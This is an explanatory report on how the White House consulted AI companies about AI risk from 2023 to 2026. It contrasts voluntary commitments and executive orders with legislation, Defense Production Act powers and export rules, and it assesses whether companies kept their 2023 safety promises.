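# White House consultations with AI companies on AI risk in 2025, and how they differ from legislation

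## What the White House and Congress can each require of AI companies

Presidents and their staff consult AI companies directly through meetings, calls, dinners and requests. These consultations drew wide attention in 2023, when the Biden administration called in company leaders to discuss the risks of AI. In 2025, under President Donald Trump, the publicised meetings dealt mostly with investment, energy, education and exports. Risk returned to the agenda in 2026. Often the only official record of a meeting is a readout, a summary that the government publishes afterwards. Consultations can lead to promises, orders or rules, but they do not create legal duties by themselves.

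Legislation can place new general duties on private firms, which a president acting alone cannot do. Without new legislation, a president can persuade companies, instruct federal agencies, or use a power that Congress has already granted. For example, if the White House wants every developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) to submit it for testing before release, officials can ask the companies to agree. To require testing, they need a statute that already allows it, or a new one.

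### Four instruments

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or by two-thirds votes over a veto; states pass their own | Everyone its terms cover, companies included | Agencies, attorneys general and courts | Repeal, expiry, or a court ruling that strikes it down |
| Agency regulation | An agency, using power that a statute grants | Everyone its terms cover, within the limits of that statute | The agency and the courts | The agency withdraws it, Congress overrides it, or a court sets it aside |
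| Executive order | The president | Federal officials; companies only where the Constitution or a statute supplies the power | The president, through control of the agencies | A president revokes it, Congress overrides it, or a court blocks it |
| Voluntary commitment | A company, usually at the government's request | Nobody, in law | No authority directly | The company withdraws it or stops keeping it |

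A federal statute is slow to make or repeal, because both chambers of Congress have to pass the same text. But if Congress has written an end date into a statute, even an uncontroversial power can lapse because Congress didn't renew it in time. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which comes up often in AI policy, has always had an end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Four of its original seven powers expired in 1953, and the rest lapsed for a time in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The latest extension, a clause in a stopgap spending bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026), runs only to 11 December 2026. That bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The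 Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* reports that a fuller bill to modernise the act had left its House committee in April with a vote of 41 to 0.

Agencies fill in the details of statutes through regulations. In the usual procedure, known as notice and comment, an agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment in writing. The agency must consider the comments and explain its final rule, and a company that objects can sue, arguing that the agency skipped a step or went beyond the statute. A company's rivals and critics can read what it asked for and respond, which they cannot do when it makes its requests in a private meeting.

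Congress exempted most export control rules from the procedure. For regulations under the Defense Production Act, it wrote a separate version that requires at least 30 days for comment and written answers to the comments, but allows a waiver for temporary rules in urgent cases. Congress can also intervene before a rule is final. In the stopgap law of September 2026, it barred the administration from putting a proposed rule on the terms of federal grants and other awards into force before 11 December.

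Executive orders are much faster than legislation. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) defines them as written instruments a president uses to issue directives. The Constitution does not mention them, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them; the authority rests on long acceptance. They are addressed to officials. A 1957 House committee study, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001), found that they usually affect private people only indirectly, and that a president has no authority over citizens except where the Constitution or a statute grants it. The indirect effect can still be large. If a president tells every agency to buy only software that meets some standard, companies that sell to agencies will start building to it.

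A valid executive order has the force of law until Congress, a president or a court undoes it, according to a Congressional Research Service primer on presidential transitions. In January 2025, for example, a federal judge temporarily blocked Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship within days of its signing, as the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's constitutional powers to issue executive orders* notes. More often, the threat to an order is that the next election will bring in a president who revokes it.

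A voluntary commitment is a public promise to the government that no law requires a company to make and no penalty directly enforces. A company can make one with little effort within days of a meeting, which is an advantage when the technology changes faster than Congress acts. Journalists, customers and the company's own staff can press it to keep the promise. But the company generally decides what the promise means in practice, and companies that haven't signed have no obligations under it.

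In section 708 of *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, Congress set out a formal way for a president to consult an industry and reach an agreement with it. The process is much more formal than a White House dinner. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence. The Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, or their delegates, attend the meetings that develop the agreement. The government announces each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead, and the public may attend unless the official in charge finds that the subject falls under a legal exemption. Each meeting is transcribed verbatim. Congress receives a copy of the agreement, which expires after five years unless officials renew it.

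Companies have a reason to accept the requirements of section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Rivals that agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, but firms that follow section 708 gain a defence against that charge if the government authorises and actively supervises what they do. An informal promise at the White House brings no such defence under the act.

### The limit on presidents acting alone

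The leading case on presidential power over private companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union gave notice of a nationwide strike. President Harry Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons, and ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over the mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The majority held that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. The majority also noted that Congress had considered authorising such seizures during the labour law debates of 1947 and had declined to do so.

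Urgency does not let a president make law for private companies. What a president can do short of that is less settled. Annenberg Classroom, a civics education site, lists five concurring opinions beside the opinion of the court, and of these, lawyers now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's. His test, in the extract that opens Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer*, depends on what Congress has done. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action defies its will. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, Jackson saw a "zone of twilight" in which the president's authority is uncertain.

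In much of AI policy, Congress has neither granted the president authority nor denied it. A president who demands information under the Defense Production Act is using power that Congress granted. A president who ordered all companies to stop training large models, without citing a statute, would have to rely on independent powers over defence and foreign affairs. That argument would be hard to win because the Supreme Court rejected it in *Youngstown*, when Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War. A court might view a narrower order about a specific danger differently. When a compulsory order took two AI models offline in 2026, the first question was which statute authorized it.

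### Powers that Congress has already granted

Three existing powers matter most for AI. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the president can demand information, records and sworn testimony from any person when necessary or appropriate to carry out the act. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to export listed goods, software or technology, and can refuse the licence or attach conditions. The federal government can also write conditions into its purchasing contracts, which companies must meet if they want the business.

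People use the name "Defense Production Act" for quite different powers. The Act has three surviving parts, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Title I lets agencies put certain contracts at the front of a company's queue and allocate materials. Title III covers loans and investments to expand production. Title VII includes the power to survey industry and provides for voluntary agreements under section 708.

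President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to seek information from companies. Directing a company's production under Title I is a much bigger step. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the act in a dispute over AI safety guardrails early in 2026, the legal publication Lawfare wrote that he probably meant Title I. It called Title I an awkward fit because Congress had designed those powers with steel mills and tank factories in mind.

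The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that even the demands for information in Biden's order stretched the act beyond its text and history. But section 705 is broad. It applies to "any person", leaves much to the president's discretion, and expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, which the act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Under that definition, the government could fairly easily justify requiring a company to disclose whether its model could help someone attack a power grid. It would find it much harder to justify a demand for information about bias in hiring software, where the Mercatus objection is strongest.

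Section 705 also has limits and penalties. Officials must define the purpose of an inquiry beforehand and make sure that no other agency already holds adequate data. They must normally keep confidential material secret. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance and to punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. For a large AI company, a court order or the prospect of prison for an executive matters more than the fine, which is trivial. Officials also use the survey power for routine purposes. In November 2026 the Commerce Department and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to industrial 3D printing. Newsroom America lists the survey among its Defense Production Act stories.

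When Congress grants a power in loose terms, a president can do a great deal with it before having to ask Congress for more, as a recent energy case shows. In July 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act, with almost no instructions on how to spend it. In March 2026 Trump signed an order that extended authority under the act to the energy secretary, and then issued findings that natural gas capacity, among other things, was essential to national defence. By October the Energy Department was putting $42 million towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Congress had provided the power and the money, but the president chose how to use them.

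Export controls and purchasing conditions have a narrower reach. Export licence rules cover what leaves the country or what foreigners may receive, so much of a company's domestic work falls outside them. Purchasing conditions apply only to firms that choose to sell to the government. Some AI companies could give up that business, but others would find it very costly to do so.

### The main actors

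The president's closest AI advisers cannot themselves fine or license a company. Their influence comes from their access to him, and the people in these roles change. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House "AI czar" in 2025 but had left the role by June 2026, when *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his warnings against overregulation. Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, helped shape the administration's AI Action Plan and was due to leave at the end of June 2026, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

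Susie Wiles, then the president's chief of staff, coordinated the departments working on AI for eight months. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that staff changes left. The White House had a new AI adviser by late September 2026, but Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, saw little reason to think the appointment would change the argument over AI safety. This turnover matters particularly for consultations, because an understanding between a company's chief executive and an adviser may not survive the adviser's departure, whereas an agency's duties under a statute pass to whoever runs the agency next.

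The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Congress created in 1976, is part of the Executive Office of the President. Its staff advise on science and coordinate policy between agencies, but they do not regulate companies.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces most of the export rules that affect advanced chips. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models in cooperation with their developers. A company may therefore work with the center voluntarily while also having to apply to the bureau for export licences.

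The consultations involve the companies that build frontier models. In 2025 the main American ones were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the computing power, often took part too, as did the chip designer Nvidia, whose sales abroad depend on the export rules.

### The cases by date

- 2023: the White House meetings on AI risk and the 2023 commitments
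- 2024–2025: the European Union, California and New York enact AI safety laws
- 2025: White House events with AI executives
- 2025: the written consultation on the AI Action Plan
- 2025: chip export rules and private meetings
- 2025–2026: Congress debates state AI laws and federal safety bills
- 2026: model testing, including the voluntary framework completed in August
- 29 September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence

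## The 2023 White House meetings and the commitments that followed

### The meeting of 4 May 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials met the heads of four AI companies at the White House on 4 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The guests were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The officials included the commerce secretary, the national security adviser, the president's chief of staff and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and President Joe Biden also joined briefly.

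According to the White House readout, the officials wanted to share their concerns about the risks of AI. They and the executives discussed how open the companies should be about their systems with policymakers and the public, how to evaluate whether the systems are safe and effective, and how to secure them against attackers. The executives agreed that more work on safeguards was needed and promised to keep talking to the administration. The readout contains no other promises and no account of who argued for what.

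MeriTalk reported that Biden told the executives AI had "enormous potential and enormous danger" and said he hoped they could "educate us" about what would best protect society. He was asking companies he might later regulate for advice on how to regulate them. That was hard to avoid in 2023 because the companies knew far more about their models than any agency did.

Most of the concrete news came out before the meeting began. That morning the White House announced $140 million for AI research institutes and said it would issue guidance on how federal agencies use AI. Seven companies had also agreed to a public evaluation of their systems, according to Akin's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023). Three of the seven, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Stability AI, were not at the meeting.

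Meta was not invited either. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (Mollman, 2023) reports that an official told CNN the White House had focused on companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products. Meta was spending heavily on AI at the time, and within three months the White House named it as one of seven "leading" companies. Officials can invite whichever companies they like to a meeting, whereas a statute covers every company that fits its terms.

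### The eight commitments

In July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce voluntary commitments on AI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

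In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

In the table, red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out what harm it can do. Model weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine its output, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

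| Commitment | What the companies promised | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for major releases, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks, tool use, self-replication and bias | Partly: the risks are specific, the amount of testing is open |
| 2. Information sharing | To set up or join a forum on safety standards, and work towards sharing information on dangers with companies and governments | Membership yes, what members share no |
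| 3. Weight security | Access only for staff who need it, and a programme to detect insider threats | Specific, but hidden inside the company |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Bounties or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or a place for AI in existing bug bounty programmes | Yes |
| 5. Labelling | Watermarks or records of origin for AI-made audio and images, and tools to detect them | Yes, by testing the products |
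| 6. Public reporting | A report on each significant new model, with safety evaluations, limitations and societal risks | Yes, though quality is harder to judge |
| 7. Research on societal risks | To empower trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children | Hardly: no measure of success |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | To support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and to support education | Hardly: almost any project would count |

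Even the clearer commitments had gaps. A company that hired two outside testers for an afternoon could say it had done external red-teaming, because nobody had defined how much was enough. The third commitment is more specific, but nobody could confirm that a company had met it unless the company let someone inspect its security arrangements.

The commitments were also narrow in scope. In the July version, those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. A company such as Salesforce or Adobe might never train a model that powerful, so for the September signatories the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. Under either wording, a cheaper and weaker model could reach millions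 of users without being covered by those commitments.

The September text also had more qualifications. Companies had to give attention to each listed danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they could share information only in ways that complied with their contracts as well as privacy law.

The White House also consulted people outside the companies that summer. Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Officials also discussed the commitments with 20 other governments. After the May meeting, the White House held another on cybersecurity at the companies' request.

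### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 Biden turned part of this into a binding rule. In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), he gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant, roughly, a powerful general-purpose model that could endanger security. Developers had to report:

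- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to meet safety objectives.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because a much smaller model could be dangerous in that field.

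Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second for AI training, in a single data centre with fast internal connections. A cluster at this threshold, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

Section 4.2 required developers only to report to the government, not to obtain a licence or pass a test, so a company with alarming results could still release its model as long as it reported them. But the duty applied to every company above the threshold, including those that had not signed the July commitments.

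President Biden cited the Defense Production Act as his authority for the AI order. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) noted that presidents had used the act routinely, and that Trump had used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to control exports of medical goods. The Mercatus Center thought such cases weakened Biden's justification, because they involved tangible supply and production crises and the AI order did not.

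Biden based another part of the order on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

By January 2024, the Commerce Department was using the act to require developers of the most powerful AI systems to submit reports, according to the White House. After a pilot survey, the department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The rule would have required companies to report every quarter, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

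Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. The order was one of 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled in a single document, reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The document's opening section gives reasons related to diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation in general, but does not mention AI. Trump also told his advisers to review what agencies had done under the cancelled orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

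The commitments were the companies' own promises, so there was no order behind them for Trump to revoke, and they formally remained in place. It is less clear whether they still apply. The companies meant them to last only until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force, and the text does not specify which government's regulations count. A company could argue that the European Union's AI Act or a state law has already released it, and no official is responsible for deciding whether that is right.

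### Did the companies keep their promises?

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. The fullest attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), came from outside government and scored all 16 signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers searched each company's own publications, using an AI search tool to find documents they had missed, and ignored press reports and leaks. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363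 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average company met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53%. OpenAI did best with 25, and Apple met only four.

| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
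| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

(The scores for Palantir and Scale AI come from the paper's indicator-by-indicator results; its main text gives 37% for both.)

The top six companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off, which may explain some of its low score. The September group had more than fifteen months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July group's business better. That seems likely, since a promise to guard model weights has little relevance to a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

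Weight security had the lowest scores. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because Palantir has a score of zero in the text and full marks in the detailed results. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next, at 34%. This is more surprising, since companies have good reason to advertise a bounty, which attracts no reports if nobody has heard of it. Red-teaming averaged 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the dangers on the White House list. They were also the only two to meet the indicator on sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models.

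Labelling had by far the highest average score, at 92%, but half of the companies did not make audio or image models and mostly got the points by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Without the four labelling indicators, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%.

The 53% figure reflects what the companies made public, so it does not show that they broke nearly half of their promises. A zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work and published nothing about it. Only the sixth commitment was mainly a promise to publish, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures private. The low score for weight security is therefore weak evidence of poor security, but much better evidence that the public cannot tell how well the weights are protected.

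In other respects the scoring was generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even where the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether a company changed anything because of its promise. The evidence stops at December 2024, three weeks before the change of president, so it doesn't cover how the companies behaved under an administration with other priorities.

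Some companies published their own accounts of how they had kept the promises, and the researchers didn't always accept them. For example, Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but the researchers wanted to see information shared beyond what was already public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its promises to what it has done. They recommended that future commitments be precise, tailored to what each kind of company does, and verifiable by the public. Each company could, for instance, publish a report after six months.

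In an earlier check, in 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as showing more evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing and public reporting. Companies can overstate their progress when replying to a journalist, while a review of published material can miss work they haven't disclosed. The two checks still agree on where the evidence was thin.

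Later research has mostly looked at other promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. Eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined updates to xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. The companies' practices may not have changed along with the documents, as the paper acknowledges, but when a company gives no reasons, outsiders have trouble telling whether it is correcting its framework or backing away from a commitment.

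*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses the 2023 commitments together with the Seoul ones. It rates voluntary commitments as failing on four of six measures of good governance and as strained on the other two. It mainly objects that the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and then interpret the results. This criticism is about how the commitments were designed, so it would apply even if every company had kept them.

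### Promises as a first draft of law

The best defence of the 2023 commitments is that they gave lawmakers something to build on. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding rules would take time, and that in the meantime the commitments offered "some measure of accountability" and a possible framework for later government action. The White House likewise said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that Executive Order 14110 had built on the commitments. Roll Call went further and reported that the order codified them.

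The two texts do overlap. In July the companies promised to test whether their models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether the models could copy themselves. In October Biden required companies to report the results of tests for the same three dangers. The companies had also promised to protect their model weights, and Biden required companies to report how they did so.

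"Codified" overstates what section 4.2 did. The section legally required a company that had promised to run tests and secure its weights to report what it had done, but did not require it to run the tests or secure the weights. The reporting requirement also did not cover several of the other promises, including the bug bounties and the research on societal risks.

The extent to which the White House set these norms is also doubtful. According to PYMNTS's *Apple Signs Biden Administration’s Commitment for AI Safety*, observers noted in July 2023 that many of the practices were already in place at AI companies. If so, the commitments partly wrote down what the leading companies were already doing. This achieves less than changing what companies do, but it can still be useful, because a written standard makes it more awkward for a company to drop a practice and gives newcomers something to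 sign.

In June 2026 Trump signed an AI order with some tasks that resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But Trump's order relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licensing or approval. The 2026 accord is also voluntary. The federal government thus moved from voluntary commitments to binding rules in 2023, then reversed that change in 2025. In the week of the first commitments, Depp (2023), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, wrote that getting beyond nonbinding statements would take action by Congress.

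State and European laws support the defence better, since they require several of the same companies to do some safety reporting. But the resemblance doesn't prove that legislators copied the White House. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before Harris met the four chief executives, although the rules for general-purpose models came later. American and European legislators were also listening to many of the same researchers and companies. The 2023 commitments probably made those laws easier to write, because companies that had publicly promised to test their models and report the results could hardly call either idea unworkable.

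## The White House events with AI executives in 2025 and what the public record shows

### Stargate, 21 January 2025

The day after he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump appeared at the White House with Oracle chairman Larry Ellison, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank. They announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centres for AI. Trump said it would invest at least $500 billion in the United States and create more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately".

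In the official transcript, the American Presidency Project's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), the executives talked about construction, jobs and medicine. Ellison described using AI to find cancer with a blood test and to design a vaccine for each patient in about 48 hours. Son expected artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, "very, very soon". He said superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never thought they could solve, and nobody suggested that such a system might also be dangerous.

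Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity, including from power stations built beside their data centres. In 2023, by contrast, the companies had made promises to the White House about safety.

Reporters asked mostly about pardons, TikTok, tariffs and Ukraine. One asked whether Trump would rescind a Biden order that opened federal land to data centres. He said he wouldn't, as he saw no reason to cancel an order that helped developers build. He had just cancelled the order that made them report their safety tests.

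The written result of the event came from the companies. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) says that Stargate "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and will begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and the other initial funders were Oracle and the investment fund MGX. The partners were still finalising their agreements. The announcement contains no commitment on safety and does not mention federal money.

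Ellison said that part of the project, ten buildings of half a million square feet each, was already under construction in Texas, although he had just told Trump that the project would be "impossible" without him. Son said that the partners had signed the deal only the day before and would not have made it if Trump had lost. These statements are compatible if the election changed the plan's size rather than whether it existed, but nobody at the event offered evidence of that.

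Some of the money may not have been new either. PBS NewsHour reported that Son had committed in December 2024 to investing $100 billion in American projects over four years. In January he described a single promise that had grown. He said he had offered $100 billion, Trump had told him to "go for" $200 billion, and now he was back with $500 billion. A few minutes later, Trump said Stargate came "in addition to" Son's separate pledge of $100 billion to $200 billion. If Son's version is right, Trump counted the same money twice.

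The four years run until January 2029, so it is too early to say whether the partners have kept the whole promise. Checking it will also be hard, because the announcement has no yearly targets and does not distinguish Stargate spending from spending on the data centres the partners were already building together.

### The education meeting, 4 September 2025

On the afternoon of 4 September, Melania Trump hosted the White House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Education, which her husband had created by executive order in April. Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, chairs it. An invited guest, writing for Independent Women (2025), lists the other members as the secretaries of agriculture, labor, education and energy, the director of the National Science Foundation and several presidential aides. All the members are government officials, which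 matters legally.

The meeting was meant to promote AI training for students and workers. More than 135 companies and other organisations had already pledged to support it, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Hosts a Meeting* (2025). Axios' *Melania on AI in education* (2025) reported that officials saw the subject largely as a matter of economic competition.

Three of the organisations spoke, according to the transcript in Rev's *Task Force on A.I. Education*:

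- Arvind Krishna committed IBM to training two million American workers in AI skills over three years.
- Sundar Pichai said that $150 million of Google's money for education and job training would go to grants for AI education and "digital well-being". The total, $1 billion over three years, was a commitment Google had already made.
- Cameron Wilson of Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools, promised to reach 25 million learners that school year and to work with 25 states over three years.

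The same day, Microsoft offered American college students free use of its Copilot assistant, and OpenAI committed to certifying ten million Americans in AI skills by 2030, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech bosses court favour with Trumps at White House dinner*. Kratsios said that the public could read all the pledges on AI.gov. The pledges are voluntary, like those of 2023, but easier to measure, since an outsider can ask IBM, for example, how many workers it has trained.

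Speakers did mention risk at this meeting, but mildly. The First Lady said that "we must manage AI's growth responsibly" and compared AI to a child who needs "watchful guidance" (White House, 2025). Wilson wanted students to learn how to use AI and to understand its risks and limits. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, acknowledged "a lot of fear out there" about jobs and said he didn't expect AI to take them all. In the same speech, he listed the repeal of "hundreds of pages" of regulation among the administration's successes. Nobody raised the dangers that the companies had promised in 2023 to test for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

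The First Lady had already helped pass a law on one harm from AI. Price and Megerian (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump hosts top tech CEOs, not including Elon Musk*, that she lobbied Congress for the Take It Down Act earlier in 2025. The act makes it a crime to post sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

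### The dinner that evening

Rain moved the president's dinner for technology executives from the Rose Garden to the State Dining Room. The guests sat at one long table with a microphone at every place. Reporters came in at 7:08 pm and had to leave at 7:33, according to *Pool Reports of September 4, 2025* (Goodin, 2025). Goodin, who attended as the pool reporter on behalf of the rest of the press, had to ask the White House for a guest list.

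*Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump's high-profile tech dinner* (Smith, 2025) has the fullest guest list. Fortune used AI to help with the article's first draft, and the article gives the wrong location for the dinner. But the number of names matches the 33 seats that Goodin counted, and the list includes every guest Goodin mentions. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to the president, two years after the Biden White House had left him out of its first meeting on AI risk. Altman and Greg Brockman came from OpenAI, Pichai and Sergey Brin from Google, and Satya Nadella from Microsoft. Apple, Oracle, Palantir and the chip companies AMD and Micron also sent senior executives. Trump's chief fundraiser and his pollster were at the table too.

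The White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025) afterwards described the evening as "discussions centered on harnessing artificial intelligence" to put the United States at the forefront of innovation. On camera, the executives thanked Trump one after another, and he asked several of them how much they were investing. The figures below come from the American Presidency Project's transcript, *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025). The last column is a rough calculation from those figures.

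| Company | Amount stated for the United States | Period stated | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least $600 billion | Through 2028 | $150 billion if the count starts in January 2025, $180 billion if it starts at the dinner |
| Apple | $600 billion | None | Cannot be calculated |
| Google | $250 billion | The next two years | $125 billion |
| Microsoft | $75–80 billion | Each year | $75–80 billion |

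The totals aren't comparable. Microsoft's figure seems the smallest by far only because Nadella gave it for a single year. The executives also didn't say how much of the money was for AI. Cook described Apple's investment in terms of manufacturing, while Zuckerberg was talking about data centres.

It is also unclear how much of this spending the companies decided on because of Trump. Apple had already made its figure public a month earlier, when it added $100 billion to its American plans. Nadella described a yearly rate of spending, not a new programme. Zuckerberg answered, "I don't know—at least $600 billion", and a microphone later caught him telling Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted". He may have meant only that he didn't know which years Trump was asking about. Even so, a figure given that way is weak evidence of a new commitment, and the White House published no document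 that would hold Meta to it.

Several guests had pressing business with the government. Trump said he had discussed coming tariffs on semiconductors with people at the table, and that companies building in the United States would not have to pay them. "Tim Cook would be in pretty good shape," he added. Google had escaped a court-ordered break-up that week, and Pichai thanked the administration for its "constructive dialogue" over the case. Executives in that position have more reason to quote a large investment figure than to tell the president on television that their products might be dangerous.

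### Was AI risk on the agenda?

None of the three events had the dangers of advanced AI as a stated subject. The transcripts of the Stargate announcement and the education meeting run from the opening remarks to the close, and nobody at either event discussed testing frontier models, securing their weights or preventing their misuse. Officials and executives may have discussed these subjects before or afterwards.

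The record of the dinner is much less complete, because the press saw only the first 25 minutes. During that time a reporter asked Trump about his concerns over China, Russia and North Korea gaining ground in AI and military power, and he answered, "I have no concerns". It would be unfair to quote that answer as his view of AI risk in general. The guests' conversation over the meal has not been made public.

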